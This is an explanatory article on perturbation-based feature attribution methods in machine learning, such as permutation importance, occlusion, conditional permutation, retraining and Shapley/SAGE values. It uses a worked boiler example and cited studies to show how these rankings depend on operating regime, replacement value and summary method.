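# Perturbation-based input attribution and how its rankings change with operating conditions

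## Removing inputs to see what a model relies on

Perturbation-based input attribution is a group of methods for finding which inputs a machine-learning model relies on. An analyst removes or alters one input at a time, measures how much the model's output or error changes, and ranks the inputs by the size of the change. Most of these methods only require running the model, so the same procedure works for a set of decision trees and for a deep neural network. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, name two practical uses: finding quantities that must be measured with high precision and situations in which the model may fail.

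Suppose a model estimates the steam output of a boiler from a thermometer, a pressure gauge and a flow meter. Over a thousand hours at half load, its average squared error is 4. An engineer blanks the thermometer, overwriting every temperature reading with one constant value, and reruns the model over the same hours. The error rises to 9. Blanking only the pressure gauge raises it to 6, and blanking only the flow meter raises it to 4.5. The increases are 5, 2 and 0.5, so the thermometer ranks first and the flow meter last.

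In general terms, the model is a function f that turns d inputs, X = (X₁, …, X_d), into a prediction of a target Y. The loss L(f(X), Y) is a number that grows as the prediction gets worse; here it is the squared error. Removal is any operation that takes away an input's information, and X₋ⱼ stands for the inputs after the removal of input j. Write r for the conditions that produced the data, and Eᵣ for an average over data from those conditions. The score of input j is then the expected loss with j removed, minus the expected loss with all inputs in place:

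Sⱼ(r) = Eᵣ[L(f(X₋ⱼ), Y)] − Eᵣ[L(f(X), Y)]

The ranking is the list of inputs in order of their scores, largest first.

A score of zero means that the model predicts equally well without the input. This can happen even when the input carries information, if f does not use it. Scores can also be negative. Fisher and colleagues describe a model that treats an input and the target as rising together when one actually falls as the other rises, so scrambling the input improves the predictions. They add that such a model is usually not the best one available. But a good model can also produce a negative score if it is used in conditions where the relation has reversed.

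Fisher and colleagues divide the two losses, whereas the formula above subtracts them. This choice doesn't affect how inputs rank under one set of conditions, because every ratio has the same denominator, but it does affect comparisons of score size between conditions. Suppose blanking the thermometer raises the boiler model's error from 4 to 9 at half load and from 16 to 24 at full load. The difference grows from 5 to 8, while the ratio falls from 2.25 to 1.5, so the model relies more on temperature at full load only if reliance is measured by the difference.

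### Two origins

Shuffling as a way of removing an input comes from statistics. In *Random Forests* (2001), Breiman used it to study a kind of model that he called "impenetrable". A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees, each trained on a random sample of the data that leaves some cases unused. Breiman shuffled one variable's values among each tree's unused cases, ran those cases down the tree, and collected the votes over the whole forest. He scored the variable by the percentage rise in misclassified cases.

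One of Breiman's datasets held the yes-or-no votes of 435 members of Congress on 16 issues, with party as the target. Shuffling the fourth vote tripled the error, and a forest trained on that vote alone had a test error of 4.3%, about the same as with all sixteen. In the diabetes data, shuffling ranked variable 2 far ahead, followed by variables 8 and 6. A forest trained on variable 2 alone had an error of 29.7%. Adding variable 8 reduced this only to 29.4%, while adding variable 6 instead reduced it to 26.4%. Breiman attributed this to variable 8 carrying some of the same information as variable 2. A forest trained with both uses both, so shuffling either one raises the error, but a forest trained without variable 8 would be almost as accurate. Shuffling an input can therefore give a different ranking from training without it.

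Occlusion, which overwrites part of the input with a fixed value, became known through image recognition. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) tested whether an image classifier locates the object in a picture or relies on the surroundings. They slid a grey square across the picture and recorded the probability that the network assigned to the correct class at each position. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face sharply lowered that probability, and the network's top label became "tennis ball" if the ball was still visible. In a photograph of a car, the output was most sensitive to the wheel, although the lettering on the car produced the strongest response in one of the network's later layers, so the strength of that response was a poor guide to what the output depended on.

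Covering parts of an image with a grey square is an easy method to understand, but *Salience Maps* (Bau, 2024) lists three drawbacks: the choice of mask is arbitrary, a single map takes hundreds of runs of the network, and each map describes only one image.

### Three choices behind every score

In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) identified 26 methods that work by removing inputs and showed that three choices specify each one: how the method removes an input, which behaviour of the model it measures, and how it summarises the effects. The choices are independent, so an analyst can combine them freely.

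Most models need a value for every input, so to remove one, the analyst has to either replace it with something else or train a new model without it. The methods that Covert and colleagues collected use zeros, preset values, blurring, values from other samples and separately trained models, among others. The choice of replacement alone can change the ranking. For instance, shuffling may pair values that never occur together, a central problem in *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019).

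The behaviour can be the prediction, as with the grey square, or the loss, as with the boiler. It can also be the distance between the model's prediction with an input missing and its prediction with all inputs. Computing this distance doesn't require the true target, so an analyst can use it on live data. But it measures only how far the output moves, so an input that pushes the output far in the wrong direction gets a high score on this measure and a negative one on the loss.

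The summary is necessary because inputs can be removed in many combinations. Ten inputs, for example, have 1,024 subsets. The summary that takes the least computation uses only the effect of removing each input alone and ignores the other combinations. The most common summary among the 26 methods is the Shapley value, an input's average contribution over all the orders in which inputs could be added.

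Five well-known methods compare as follows.

| Method | Removal | Behaviour | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Overwrite with a fixed value | Prediction for one sample | One input or patch at a time |
| Permutation importance | Shuffle across samples | Average loss over a dataset | One input at a time |
| Conditional permutation | Shuffle among samples whose other inputs are similar | Average loss over a dataset | One input at a time |
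| Leave-one-out retraining | Train a separate model without the input | Average loss over a dataset | One input at a time |
| SHAP | Average over possible values of the missing inputs | Prediction for one sample | Shapley value |

Permutation importance and leave-one-out retraining differ only in the removal column. If they disagree on the same data, as they would over Breiman's variable 8, and the scores are precise enough, the removal method explains the disagreement. Occlusion and permutation importance differ in two columns, so a disagreement between them is harder to explain.

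The boiler score fits into this scheme directly. Covert and colleagues assign a value to every set of inputs, which for the average loss is v(S) = −E[L(F(X_S), Y)], where F is the model's prediction when it has only the inputs in S. The minus sign makes informative sets valuable. In a shorter paper, *Feature Removal Is A Unifying Principle For Model Explanation Methods* (2020), the same three authors write the one-at-a-time summary as the value of the full set D minus the value of the set without input j. Put the loss into that expression and the two minus signs turn it round:

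v(D) − v(D without j) = E[L without j] − E[L with all inputs]

This is the same as Sⱼ, except that the average E is written without r. The three choices don't specify which data to average over, so comparing rankings between conditions requires a fourth choice that does.

### One prediction or a whole dataset

Zeiler and Fergus explained individual images, while Breiman scored each variable over all his cases. For methods that measure the loss, the score for one sample is sⱼ(x, y) = L(f(x₋ⱼ), y) − L(f(x), y), and the dataset score Sⱼ is the average of the sample scores.

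Averaging an input's score over a dataset hides rare events. If removing a boiler's leak detector leaves the squared error unchanged in 99 hours out of 100 and raises it by 50 in the other hour, the detector's dataset score is 0.5. A flow meter whose removal raises the squared error by 0.5 every hour gets the same score. Someone deciding which instrument to do without would want to know how the two differ.

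Averaging an input's score over a dataset makes sense when the input represents the same thing in every sample, as a sensor does. For images the average is often meaningless, because the upper left corner may show a dog's face in one photograph and sky in the next, and its average score doesn't describe any particular object.

### Operating regimes

An operating regime is a set of conditions under which the model runs, with its own distribution of inputs and its own relation between inputs and target. Half load and full load are two regimes of the boiler.

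In a radio receiver, the operating condition can be the signal-to-noise ratio, which is the power of the wanted signal relative to the noise. *Explainable AI for Enhancing Efficiency of DL-based Channel Estimation* (Gizzini, Medjahdi and colleagues, 2024) studies a receiver in which a small neural network refines estimates of how the radio channel has distorted the signal. The network's inputs are the estimates for 52 narrow frequency bands, or subcarriers. When the ratio falls, the network still receives an estimate for each subcarrier, but the estimates are less reliable. This change is gradual, so an analyst can track how the ranking of the inputs responds step by step.

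Flow types in fluid dynamics have no such scale. *Progressive Mixture-of-Experts with autoencoder routing for continual RANS turbulence modelling* (Ji, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes each point of a simulated flow by seven quantities, including the distance to the nearest wall and the pressure gradient along the streamline. It uses the same seven for the wake of an airfoil, a channel, a row of hills and a square duct. Different inputs ranked highest for different flows, which is unsurprising because walls shape the whole of a channel flow and matter much less in a wake.

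When a language model answers a question from a set of documents, each passage is an input, and the length of the prompt can define the operating condition. Removing one of three passages may remove the answer, but if there are fifty, another passage may well repeat the answer. The short and long prompts also contain different sets of inputs, so an analyst has to group the passages, for instance by position or source, before comparing the two rankings.

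Many published rankings pool data from several regimes. Suppose that at full load, blanking the boiler's thermometer adds 8 to the error and blanking its pressure gauge adds 10. If four fifths of the data come from half load, the pooled scores are 5.6 for the thermometer and 3.6 for the gauge. An engineer who reads only the pooled ranking would protect the thermometer at full load, even though losing the gauge would add more error there.

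### Fixed and adapted models

That calculation used the same model from half load to full load. A fixed model is one trained model that the analyst examines in every regime, whereas an adapted model is retrained for each regime. Ji and colleagues built an adapted router, which has a separate small network for each type of flow and adds one for each new type.

To find out which sensor failure would hurt a finished model most at full load, one has to test that model without retraining it. If the aim is instead to learn which quantities carry information about the steam output at full load, it is better to retrain, because little can be learned about this from a model trained only at half load.

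Retraining for a new regime differs from leave-one-out retraining, which retrains without one input within a single regime. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues, 2026) defines the leave-one-out score as the expected loss of the best model without the input minus that of the best model with all inputs. Because the score compares two models, Fisher and colleagues call it "algorithm reliance", in contrast to the "model reliance" of a single fixed model. Suppose two thermometers on the boiler always give the same reading and the model uses only one. Blanking that one ruins the predictions, but retraining without it does not increase the loss, because the new model can use the other.

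Retraining can also change the rankings for reasons unrelated to the regime. Models that predict equally well can rely on different inputs, which statisticians call the Rashomon effect. Paillard and colleagues trace it to random choices in training, such as a network's starting weights, and point out that a different training sample can also shift the scores. An engineer who trains twice on the same half-load data may therefore get two different rankings. If she trains once for half load and once for full load, some of the difference between the rankings may be unrelated to the load.

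The boiler's pressure gauge ranks second at half load and first at full load. Apart from chance, this difference could have several causes. The data may differ, because at full load the readings cover another range or pressure is more closely related to steam output. The model may differ, if the engineer retrained it in between. Or removing an input may have a different effect, even though she followed the same procedure, because the constant she substitutes for the temperatures is an ordinary reading at half load and an impossible one at full load.

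## How an input is removed, and what replaces it

The engineer removed the boiler's thermometer from the model's inputs by replacing all its readings with one constant. She could also have added errors to the readings, swapped them between hours, estimated them from the other instruments, or trained a new model without them. These methods measure different things and require very different amounts of computation.

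| Removal | What takes the input's place | What the score measures | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed value | Zero, the mean or another constant | The effect of that particular value | One run over the data per input |
| Blur | An average of nearby pixels | The loss of fine detail | One run per patch |
| Added noise | The original value plus a random error | The effect of lower precision | A few runs per input |
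| Shuffling | The input's value from another sample | The effect of an ordinary but unrelated value | A few runs per input |
| Conditional permutation | A value that fits the sample's other inputs | The loss of what the other inputs don't already reveal | A model of each input given the others |
| Generated infill | Content from a generative model | The same, for a patch of an image | A generative model and slow runs |
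| Leave-one-out retraining | Nothing | How much better a model can do with the input than without it | One training per input |

Every method except the last runs the trained model on altered inputs, and the model can behave differently on these than on real ones.

### Fixed values and blur

Replacing an input with a fixed value removes it only if the model treats that value as uninformative. *Techniques for Interpretable Machine Learning* (2018) warns that a green patch can act as evidence for the class "grass" in an image classifier. The usual choice for photographs is grey, which is close to the average pixel, but *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that grey pixels can also contribute to a decision.

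Replacing an input with a fixed value can also change it too little. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024) note in *From Flexibility to Manipulation* that setting a pixel to zero may have no effect if the background is already black. Average colours can cause the same problem. In *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations*, Sokol and Flach (2020) used a photograph that a classifier had labelled "Eskimo dog" with 83% probability. They divided it into segments and covered all but one. The probability fell only to 77% when they filled each covered segment with its own average colour, but to 9% when they used black. The average colours had left a coarse version of the picture, with many of its outlines, so an analyst who used them would conclude that hardly any segment mattered.

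Blurring has the same weakness. It removes fine texture but leaves large shapes such as mountains, so Covert and colleagues don't count it as full removal.

Subramanian, Gururani and colleagues (2022), in *Anomalous Behaviour in Loss-Gradient Based Interpretability Methods*, measured how much the replacement constant matters on a simple task, telling handwritten zeros from ones. They ranked the 784 pixels of each image by how the network's loss responds to small changes in them, then covered all but the top two. With the dataset mean as the replacement value, the network was still right 99.5% of the time. With the darkest value in the image, accuracy fell to 78.7%. Both runs kept the same two pixels, so the replacement value alone accounts for the drop. When they used the brightest value, the pattern reversed, and removing the low-ranked pixels did the damage that removing the high-ranked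 ones had done before. They suggest that the network relies on edges between light and dark, which some replacement values preserve and others destroy.

They also found that covering the lowest-ranked tenth of the pixels raised the model's accuracy on all ten digits from 99.0% to 99.6%. But their ranking used each image's correct label, which isn't available when the model is in use, so the choice of pixels may have revealed part of the answer.

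Training can make a constant replacement value more neutral. If some training samples have zeros in place of missing inputs, the model can learn that a zero means "missing", as in one of the methods that Covert and colleagues describe. Some models need no replacement, such as text classifiers, which usually accept sentences of any length, so an analyst can delete a word.

### Added noise

Adding noise to an input removes only part of its information, so the score measures how sensitive the model is to imprecise readings. That measure is useful for a sensor that degrades slowly before it fails.

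The score depends on how much noise the analyst adds. In a linear model f(X) = β₀ + β₁X₁ + … + β_dX_d, independent noise with variance σ² on input j raises the expected squared error by βⱼ²σ². If σ is the same number for every input, the ranking depends on the units. Switching the boiler's pressure gauge from bar to kilopascals divides its coefficient by 100 and its score by 10,000. Scaling the noise to each input's standard deviation removes this dependence on units.

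Adding a small amount of noise can also fail to reveal a threshold. If a model changes its prediction sharply above 300 degrees and the readings stay near 200, noise of a few degrees will not show the change. An analyst can train a second network to find how much noise each input tolerates, as Gizzini and colleagues did for their radio receiver, instead of fixing the amount in advance.

### Shuffling and extrapolation

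Shuffling an input replaces each of its values with one that occurs in the data. For a linear model fitted by least squares, the expected score is 2βⱼ²Var(Xⱼ), where βⱼ is the input's coefficient and Var(Xⱼ) is its variance. This is twice the expected score from replacing the input with its mean, because the shuffled replacement varies as well as the original.

A replacement value may be ordinary on its own and still not fit the rest of the sample. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of retired children and people who finished high school before they were born. The model had no training data for such cases, so it has to extrapolate, and the score partly reflects how it does so.

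Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, traced this effect in simulations. (This was the first version of *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*, which has Zhou as third author.) They used two inputs, X₁ and X₂, with a correlation of 0.9. The target equalled X₁ plus a little noise, so X₂ had no influence on it. The data lay close to a diagonal line, with X₂ high when X₁ was high. They trained random forests on 200 such points and then shuffled X₂.

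A decision tree divides the input space into boxes and predicts the average target of the training points in each box. Hardly any training points have high X₁ and low X₂, so a box that covers this corner must extend along one edge or the other to include some data. If it extends towards high X₂, its average comes from the upper end of the diagonal and is correct, but if it extends towards low X₁, its average comes from the lower end and is wrong. The forest averages many trees and predicts something in between. Shuffling X₂ moves many points into such corners, so the error rises and X₂ gets a positive score, although the target doesn't depend on it.

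The predictions of a hundred neural networks trained on data of this kind differed much more in the empty corners than near the diagonal, so part of the score came from chance.

Hooker and Mentch simulated ten inputs with known coefficients. The first five each had a coefficient of 1, and the others had 0, 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. When the inputs were independent, shuffling ranked them correctly for random forests, neural networks and linear models. When the first two had a correlation of 0.9, the forests and neural networks ranked them above the other three inputs with a coefficient of 1, and often above the input with 1.2. The linear models kept the correct order because the true relation was linear, so their predictions were still right for combinations of values absent from the training data.

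More data only partly solved the problem. In another version, the correlated pair had coefficients of 0.8 and should have ranked below the three inputs with a coefficient of 1. As the sample grew from 100 towards 5,000, the error disappeared at low correlations but only shrank at high ones, where the pair never dropped to its correct rank.

### Conditional permutation

Conditional permutation avoids most impossible combinations of input values. In its simplest form, it groups samples with similar values of the other inputs and shuffles the input of interest within each group. Narrower groups prevent more of these combinations but leave fewer samples to exchange.

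Fisher and colleagues describe a version without groups. The analyst predicts the input from the other inputs by regression, shuffles the prediction errors across samples, and adds them back to the predictions. Borgonovo and colleagues show that this can still create impossible values. In their example, two inputs range from 0 to 1 with a correlation of 0.95. If the prediction is close to 1, adding an error from another sample can produce a value above 1.

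Their remedy works on the rank of each value within its own input instead of the value itself:

1. Convert each input to a scale on which it follows a normal distribution, so that the lowest reading becomes the lowest normal score, and so on.
2. Predict the input from the others on that scale, shuffle the errors and add them back.
3. Convert the result to the original scale.

The last step can only return values within the observed range. Borgonovo and colleagues prove that the new points follow the same distribution as the original data if the inputs form a Gaussian copula, which roughly means they are jointly normal on the converted scale. Many real inputs don't meet this condition, so the new points may still be unrealistic. This can happen, for example, when one instrument reads highest while another is in the middle of its range.

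The main drawback of this method is that it needs a model of each input given the others. Hooker and Mentch could calculate this exactly because they had designed the data themselves, but they say this is rarely possible in practice. With many continuous inputs, even a good approximation is difficult. The main theoretical case for the method comes from Covert and colleagues, who argue that averaging over the values an input could take, given the others, is the only way of removing it that is consistent with the standard axioms of probability.

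### Retraining without the input

Leave-one-out retraining needs neither a replacement value nor a model of the inputs, but it needs a new training run for each input, which means three runs for the boiler and 52 for the radio receiver's subcarriers. For a large network, this may take too much compute.

A variant is to shuffle the input in the training data and train a new model on it. The new model learns to ignore the input but still has the same number of inputs as the original, which makes the two models easier to compare statistically. Hooker and Mentch tried both kinds of retraining and conditional permutation on their ten inputs, and all three methods produced about the same order. Each member of the correlated pair can partly stand in for the other, so these methods lowered the pair's rank, whereas ordinary shuffling had raised it.

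Shuffling and the retraining variant were also compared on real data, using a random forest that predicted the logarithm of hourly bicycle rentals from 14 inputs. Many inputs ranked similarly under both methods, but temperature ranked high after shuffling and low after retraining. An analyst who kept only the top inputs from shuffling might have chosen temperature over the input for year, which could harm later models.

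The true importance of temperature for bicycle rentals is unknown, so this comparison can't show which ranking is right. The rankings may disagree because of extrapolation, or because temperature shares information with other inputs, such as the time of year, as Breiman's variable 8 did with variable 2.

### What shuffling still measures

The second explanation underlies a defence of ordinary shuffling. In *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, Molnar, König and colleagues (2020) accept that shuffling correlated inputs leads to extrapolation and can mislead. But they add that it gives insight into the model's mechanism, and that conditional permutation measures something else and is no substitute. They describe the score from ordinary shuffling as true to the model but not to the data. An input that the model uses can score high even if another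 input carries the same information. Under conditional permutation, an input scores high only if the model uses it and it adds something the other inputs lack.

A linear model shows the difference without any extrapolation error. Suppose that three inputs each have a variance of 1. X₁ and X₂ have coefficients of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. X₃ has a coefficient of 0.5 and is independent of both. Knowing X₂ leaves X₁ with a variance of only 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. Hooker and Mentch show that, for linear models, conditional permutation and leave-one-out retraining use this remaining variance where shuffling uses the full variance. The rises in squared error are then:

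| Removal | X₁ | X₂ | X₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overwrite with the mean | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Shuffle | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Conditional permutation | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.5 |
| Leave-one-out retraining | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.25 |

X₃ moves from last place to first, although the data are the same in every row. X₁ and X₂ matter as a pair despite their low scores, since retraining without both raises the error by 3.8, twenty times as much as retraining without only one of them. For this reason, Hooker and Mentch recommend removing correlated inputs together as well as separately, and Molnar and colleagues suggest shuffling them as a group, which preserves the combinations within it.

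The defence also applies to the simulated forest in which an irrelevant input received a positive score. The forest's predictions did depend on X₂ in the empty corners, so the score was correct about the forest even though it was misleading about the target. This dependence matters if the model will receive inputs from those corners. It won't in normal operation, but a faulty pressure gauge that gives random readings next to a working thermometer produces such inputs, and an engineer preparing for that fault should want to know how the model responds. The same score is a poor guide to which quantities determine the steam output.

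### Generated infill

For images, the counterpart of conditional permutation is to have a generative model fill the removed region with a plausible patch based on the surrounding pixels. This is slow, and a patch can look convincing but still differ from the classifier's training data, as Qiu, Yang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI*. The generator may also restore what the analyst wanted to remove. If she covers one of a dog's ears, a good generator will probably paint another ear in its place, so the original ear gets a low score.

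Qiu and colleagues keep the replacements that are quick to compute and correct the classifier's output instead. They estimate how closely each altered image resembles the training data, on a scale from 0 for a completely grey image to 1 for the original, and multiply the output by this number so that unrealistic images count for less. The correction depends on the quality of the estimate, which comes from another trained network.

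### Measured effects of replacement value, patch size and segmentation

In *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) covered randomly chosen patches of photographs and recorded the probability that the classifier still gave to the original class, averaged over different amounts of covering. They varied what replaced the covered patches, the number of patches, their shape and the classifier. The replacement made the largest difference, with a typical variation of 0.188 on a scale from 0 to 1. The number of patches came next at 0.074, followed by the classifier at 0.055 and the shape at 0.037.

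Infill from a diffusion model, a type of image generator, preserved the most probability. Patches from other training images, the counterpart of shuffling, preserved little. Each patch came from a real photograph but contradicted the rest of the picture. Two classifiers with the same architecture responded very differently to patches of a constant colour, because one had learned during training to ignore them.

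A high remaining probability can mean either that the classifier handles the replaced regions well or that those regions still contain information about the object. Blücher and colleagues take it as a sign that the replacement is reliable. But the Eskimo dog's probability stayed at 77% with nearly everything painted over, and Sokol and Flach took this as a sign that the average colours had failed to remove the information.

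The best patch size depends on the replacement. Constant colours and patches from other images worked better with a few large patches, while infill worked better with many small ones, which are easier to fill in convincingly. The pixels in a very small patch are often nearly uniform, so replacing them with their average colour barely changes them. Wickstrøm and colleagues also warn that altering only a few pixels can trigger the kind of erratic response that adversarial attacks exploit.

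The effect of patch shape also depended on the replacement method. Patches that follow the outlines of objects raised the remaining probability for the simple replacements, possibly because the outline itself reveals the object. They lowered it for infill, which had to fit an irregular piece into its surroundings.

In *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, Pihlgren and Främling (2024) compared the quality of rankings from over 300 combinations of segmentation, sampling scheme and scoring formula, using 1,000 photographs and three networks. Their quality score, in per cent, is higher when covering the top-ranked pixels lowers the network's output quickly and covering the bottom-ranked ones lowers it slowly. Replacing a grid of 49 squares with about 49 segments of similar colour raised the average score from 15.0 to 17.4 for one common formula and from 15.8 to 18.0 for another.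 With the colour segments, switching among the four formulas tested under the same sampling schemes changed the score by at most 0.9. Segmentation therefore mattered more than the formula, although papers on new methods usually emphasise the formula. The scores don't measure how many patches changed rank, which is hard to count because a square and a colour segment are different inputs.

The replacement also affects the tests that researchers use to choose between explanation methods. In these tests, researchers cover image patches in the order a method ranks them and record how quickly the prediction changes. Blücher and colleagues ran 40 versions of the test on the same 100 photographs, varying the replacement, the number of patches and the classifier. Covering the most important patches first produced 17 different orders of the explanation methods, and covering the least important first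 produced 23. Much of this disagreement came from the replacement itself, which lowers the prediction even if the patches are chosen at random. Blücher and colleagues subtracted one test's result from the other's to cancel this shared effect. This left seven orders, which differed only among neighbouring methods and those near the bottom.

The same experiments also compared rankings of patches, not just of methods. Blücher and colleagues ranked patches by Shapley values computed with different replacements, then tested each ranking with different replacements. When the test used the mean colour, the ranking made with the mean colour scored 0.044 higher than the one made with simple infill from neighbouring pixels. When the test used that infill, the ranking made with it scored 0.070 higher. The two rankings must therefore order some patches differently, and each better predicted the effect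 of removing patches with its own replacement.

### Replacement values in different regimes

An input's mean can be an ordinary value at half load and an impossible one at full load. Suppose a boiler's thermometer reads between 180 and 240 degrees at half load, with a mean of 210, and between 290 and 330 at full load, with a mean of 310. If four fifths of the data come from half load, the global mean is 230. That is normal at half load, but at full load it is 60 degrees below the lowest reading and falsely indicates half load. The thermometer's score at full load then includes the error caused by this false reading. In a linear model, that part of the score grows with the square of the distance between 230 and 310.

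The same thing happens with zeros if the model receives standardised inputs. Standardising subtracts the training mean from each input, so a zero stands for the global mean.

The alternative is the regime mean, which is 210 at half load and 310 at full load. Each is an ordinary reading at its load. But the model can still infer from a constant 310 that the boiler is at full load, so the score only measures how much the model relies on variation within that load. If the model uses the thermometer mainly to distinguish the two loads, the thermometer will get a low score at both, even though the model would do badly without it.

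The regime mean is therefore better for testing whether the model follows small temperature changes more closely at full load, and the global mean for predicting what happens if the control system substitutes 230 degrees whenever the thermometer fails. If the thermometer rises in the ranking at full load under the global mean but not under the regime mean, the replacement value is the likely cause, since the data and the model are the same in both calculations.

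Shuffling involves the same choice. If the engineer draws replacement temperatures for full load from the pooled data, four out of five will come from half load. Shuffling only among full-load hours avoids this. It is a crude form of conditional permutation, with load as the only condition, and it can still pair a high temperature with a low pressure even when the two rise and fall together within full load.

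## Scoring inputs one at a time or in combination

After choosing a replacement for the boiler's temperature readings, the engineer must still decide which change in the model to measure, and whether to remove those readings alone or together with readings from other instruments. Either decision can change the ranking, even if the data, model and removal method stay the same.

### Output, loss and task measures

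An input can strongly affect a model's output without making it more accurate. Suppose the steam output is Y = T + F, where temperature T and flow F are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. A badly fitted model gives flow twice the correct weight and predicts T + 2F, so its mean squared error is 1. If the engineer replaces the flow reading with its mean, the model predicts T and the error is still 1, because the prediction now misses by F in the opposite direction.

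| Instrument overwritten | Average squared change in output | Rise in average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer | 1 | 1 |
| Flow meter | 4 | 0 |

The flow meter ranks first when instruments are scored by how much perturbing them changes the number on the control panel, and last when they are scored by how much perturbing them increases that number's error. It therefore has the most influence on the number but contributes the least to its accuracy.

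Faulty data can make loss-based and output-based scores differ in the same way. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, tested a model of a bank's marketing calls on data in which every month number was one too high. The month's loss-based score fell far below its usual level, which pointed to the fault. An output-based score might have changed little, since the model was still responding to the month.

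A popular way to rank inputs is to average the size of their SHAP values over a dataset. This ignores the true target, as Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024) note in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) compares output scores with loss scores for a model that predicts mortality from US health survey data. Removing inputs that were helpful according to their loss scores raised the average loss far more than removing inputs chosen by output score. Removing inputs that were harmful according to their loss scores lowered the loss, which removing inputs by output score never did.

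The loss may differ from what the user cares about. Suppose a radio receiver reads a bit as 1 whenever its output is above zero. For two bits whose target outputs are both 1, it outputs 0.9 and 0.1. Without subcarrier A it would output 0.2 and 0.1, and without subcarrier B it would output 0.9 and −0.1. Removing A adds more to the total squared error than removing B (0.63 versus 0.40), but only removing B causes a bit error. Counting bit errors instead is coarse, because every subcarrier scores zero if no single removal flips a bit.

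Wolock, Gilbert and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing variable importance in survival analysis using machine learning*, argue that the measure should depend on the purpose of the predictions. They study HIV vaccine trials, whose organisers try to recruit people at high risk of infection. For this purpose, a model only has to rank people correctly by risk. The AUC measures this as the probability that someone who acquires HIV by a certain date has a higher risk score than someone who doesn't. Halving every score would leave the AUC unchanged but would change the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome.

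### Four summaries of the same boiler

Whatever the analyst measures, she can summarise it in several ways. Let v(S) be the value of a set of inputs S, now counted as the reduction in average loss compared with always predicting the average. This shifts the earlier definition by a constant, so that the empty set has a value of zero. With D as the full set, the four summaries are:

| Summary | Score |
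|---|---|
| Remove one input j | v(D) − v(D without j) |
| Add one input j | v({j}) − v(∅) |
| Remove a group G | v(D) − v(D without G) |
| Shapley value | The average of v(S with j) − v(S) over all orders of adding inputs, where S is the set already added |

Suppose the boiler has two thermometers, A and B, that always give the same reading, and a flow meter independent of them. The steam output has a variance of 6, of which temperature explains 4, flow explains 1, and the remaining 1 is unpredictable. Removing an input here means making the best possible prediction from the inputs that remain.

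| Inputs available | Average squared error | Value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 0 |
| Flow meter | 5 | 1 |
| One or both thermometers | 2 | 4 |
| Flow meter and one or both thermometers | 1 | 5 |

The scores follow by subtraction:

| Instrument | Remove | Add | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer A | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Thermometer B | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Flow meter | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both thermometers as one group | 4 | 4 | 4 |

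Each thermometer scores zero when removed alone because the other gives the same reading. The flow meter therefore ranks first when the engineer removes instruments one at a time, although the two thermometers together explain four times as much. If the thermometers agree at half load but drift apart at full load, their zero scores apply only at half load.

Adding inputs one at a time has the opposite weakness. Suppose an alarm sounds when exactly one of two valves is open, and each valve is open half the time, independently of the other. Knowing one valve's position doesn't help predict the alarm, but the two positions together determine it. Adding one valve to the empty set gives that valve a score of zero, while removing one from the full set gives it the entire value. The Shapley value gives each valve half.

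### Removing groups

Removing one input at a time can also make useless inputs look important. Ewald and colleagues describe a model that subtracts one input from an identical one, so its output is always zero. Neither input is related to the target. Shuffling one of them breaks the match and raises the average squared error from 1 to 3, so each input gets a score of 2. If the analyst shuffles the two together, they still cancel and the score is zero.

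*Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot* (Au, Herbinger and colleagues, 2021) defines this joint shuffling for any group of inputs. It also measures what the group contributes on its own, compared with a model that has no inputs. In the boiler, the thermometers score 4 on both measures because the flow meter is independent of them. A group that scores much higher alone than alongside the other inputs shares information with them.

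An analyst can group inputs using knowledge of the system, such as which sensors are on the same pipe, or using correlations in the data. Grouping thermometer A with the flow meter gives a score of only 1, because thermometer B still supplies the temperature.

Scoring inputs as a group also helps when deciding what to measure. Trial organisers might want to drop a set of intrusive questions about behaviour, and Wolock and colleagues define the importance of such a set as the fall in the best achievable performance without it. Scoring each question separately could make every one look dispensable, even if dropping them all would hurt performance.

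### Shapley values and SAGE

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a team's earnings among its members. For input j it is

φⱼ = (1/d) Σ [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)] / C(d − 1, |S|)

The sum runs over every set S that doesn't contain j, and C(d − 1, |S|) is the number of such sets with the same size as S. The formula therefore averages the input's contribution within each set size and then across the d sizes. Thermometer A adds 4 to the empty set. It adds 0 to the set containing only thermometer B and 4 to the set containing only the flow meter, for an average of 2. It adds 0 to the set containing both. Its score is the average of 4, 2 and 0, which is 2.

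Covert and colleagues apply the formula to a model's loss over a whole dataset and call the results SAGE values. The value of a set is

v(S) = E[L(f_∅, Y)] − E[L(f_S(X_S), Y)]

where f_S is the model's average prediction over the values that the missing inputs could take, given those in S, and f_∅ is its average prediction overall. SAGE values add up to the model's total reduction in loss, which is 5 for the boiler. They also equal the average, over all samples, of the Shapley values for the loss on each sample.

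Perfectly correlated inputs always get the same SAGE value. If the readings of thermometers A and B are perfectly correlated, B gets the same value as A even if the model uses only A, because f_S is conditioned on the inputs in S and B's reading determines A's. In practice, the algorithm usually draws the missing values independently of the inputs in S, which is easier. An input that the model ignores then gets a value of zero.

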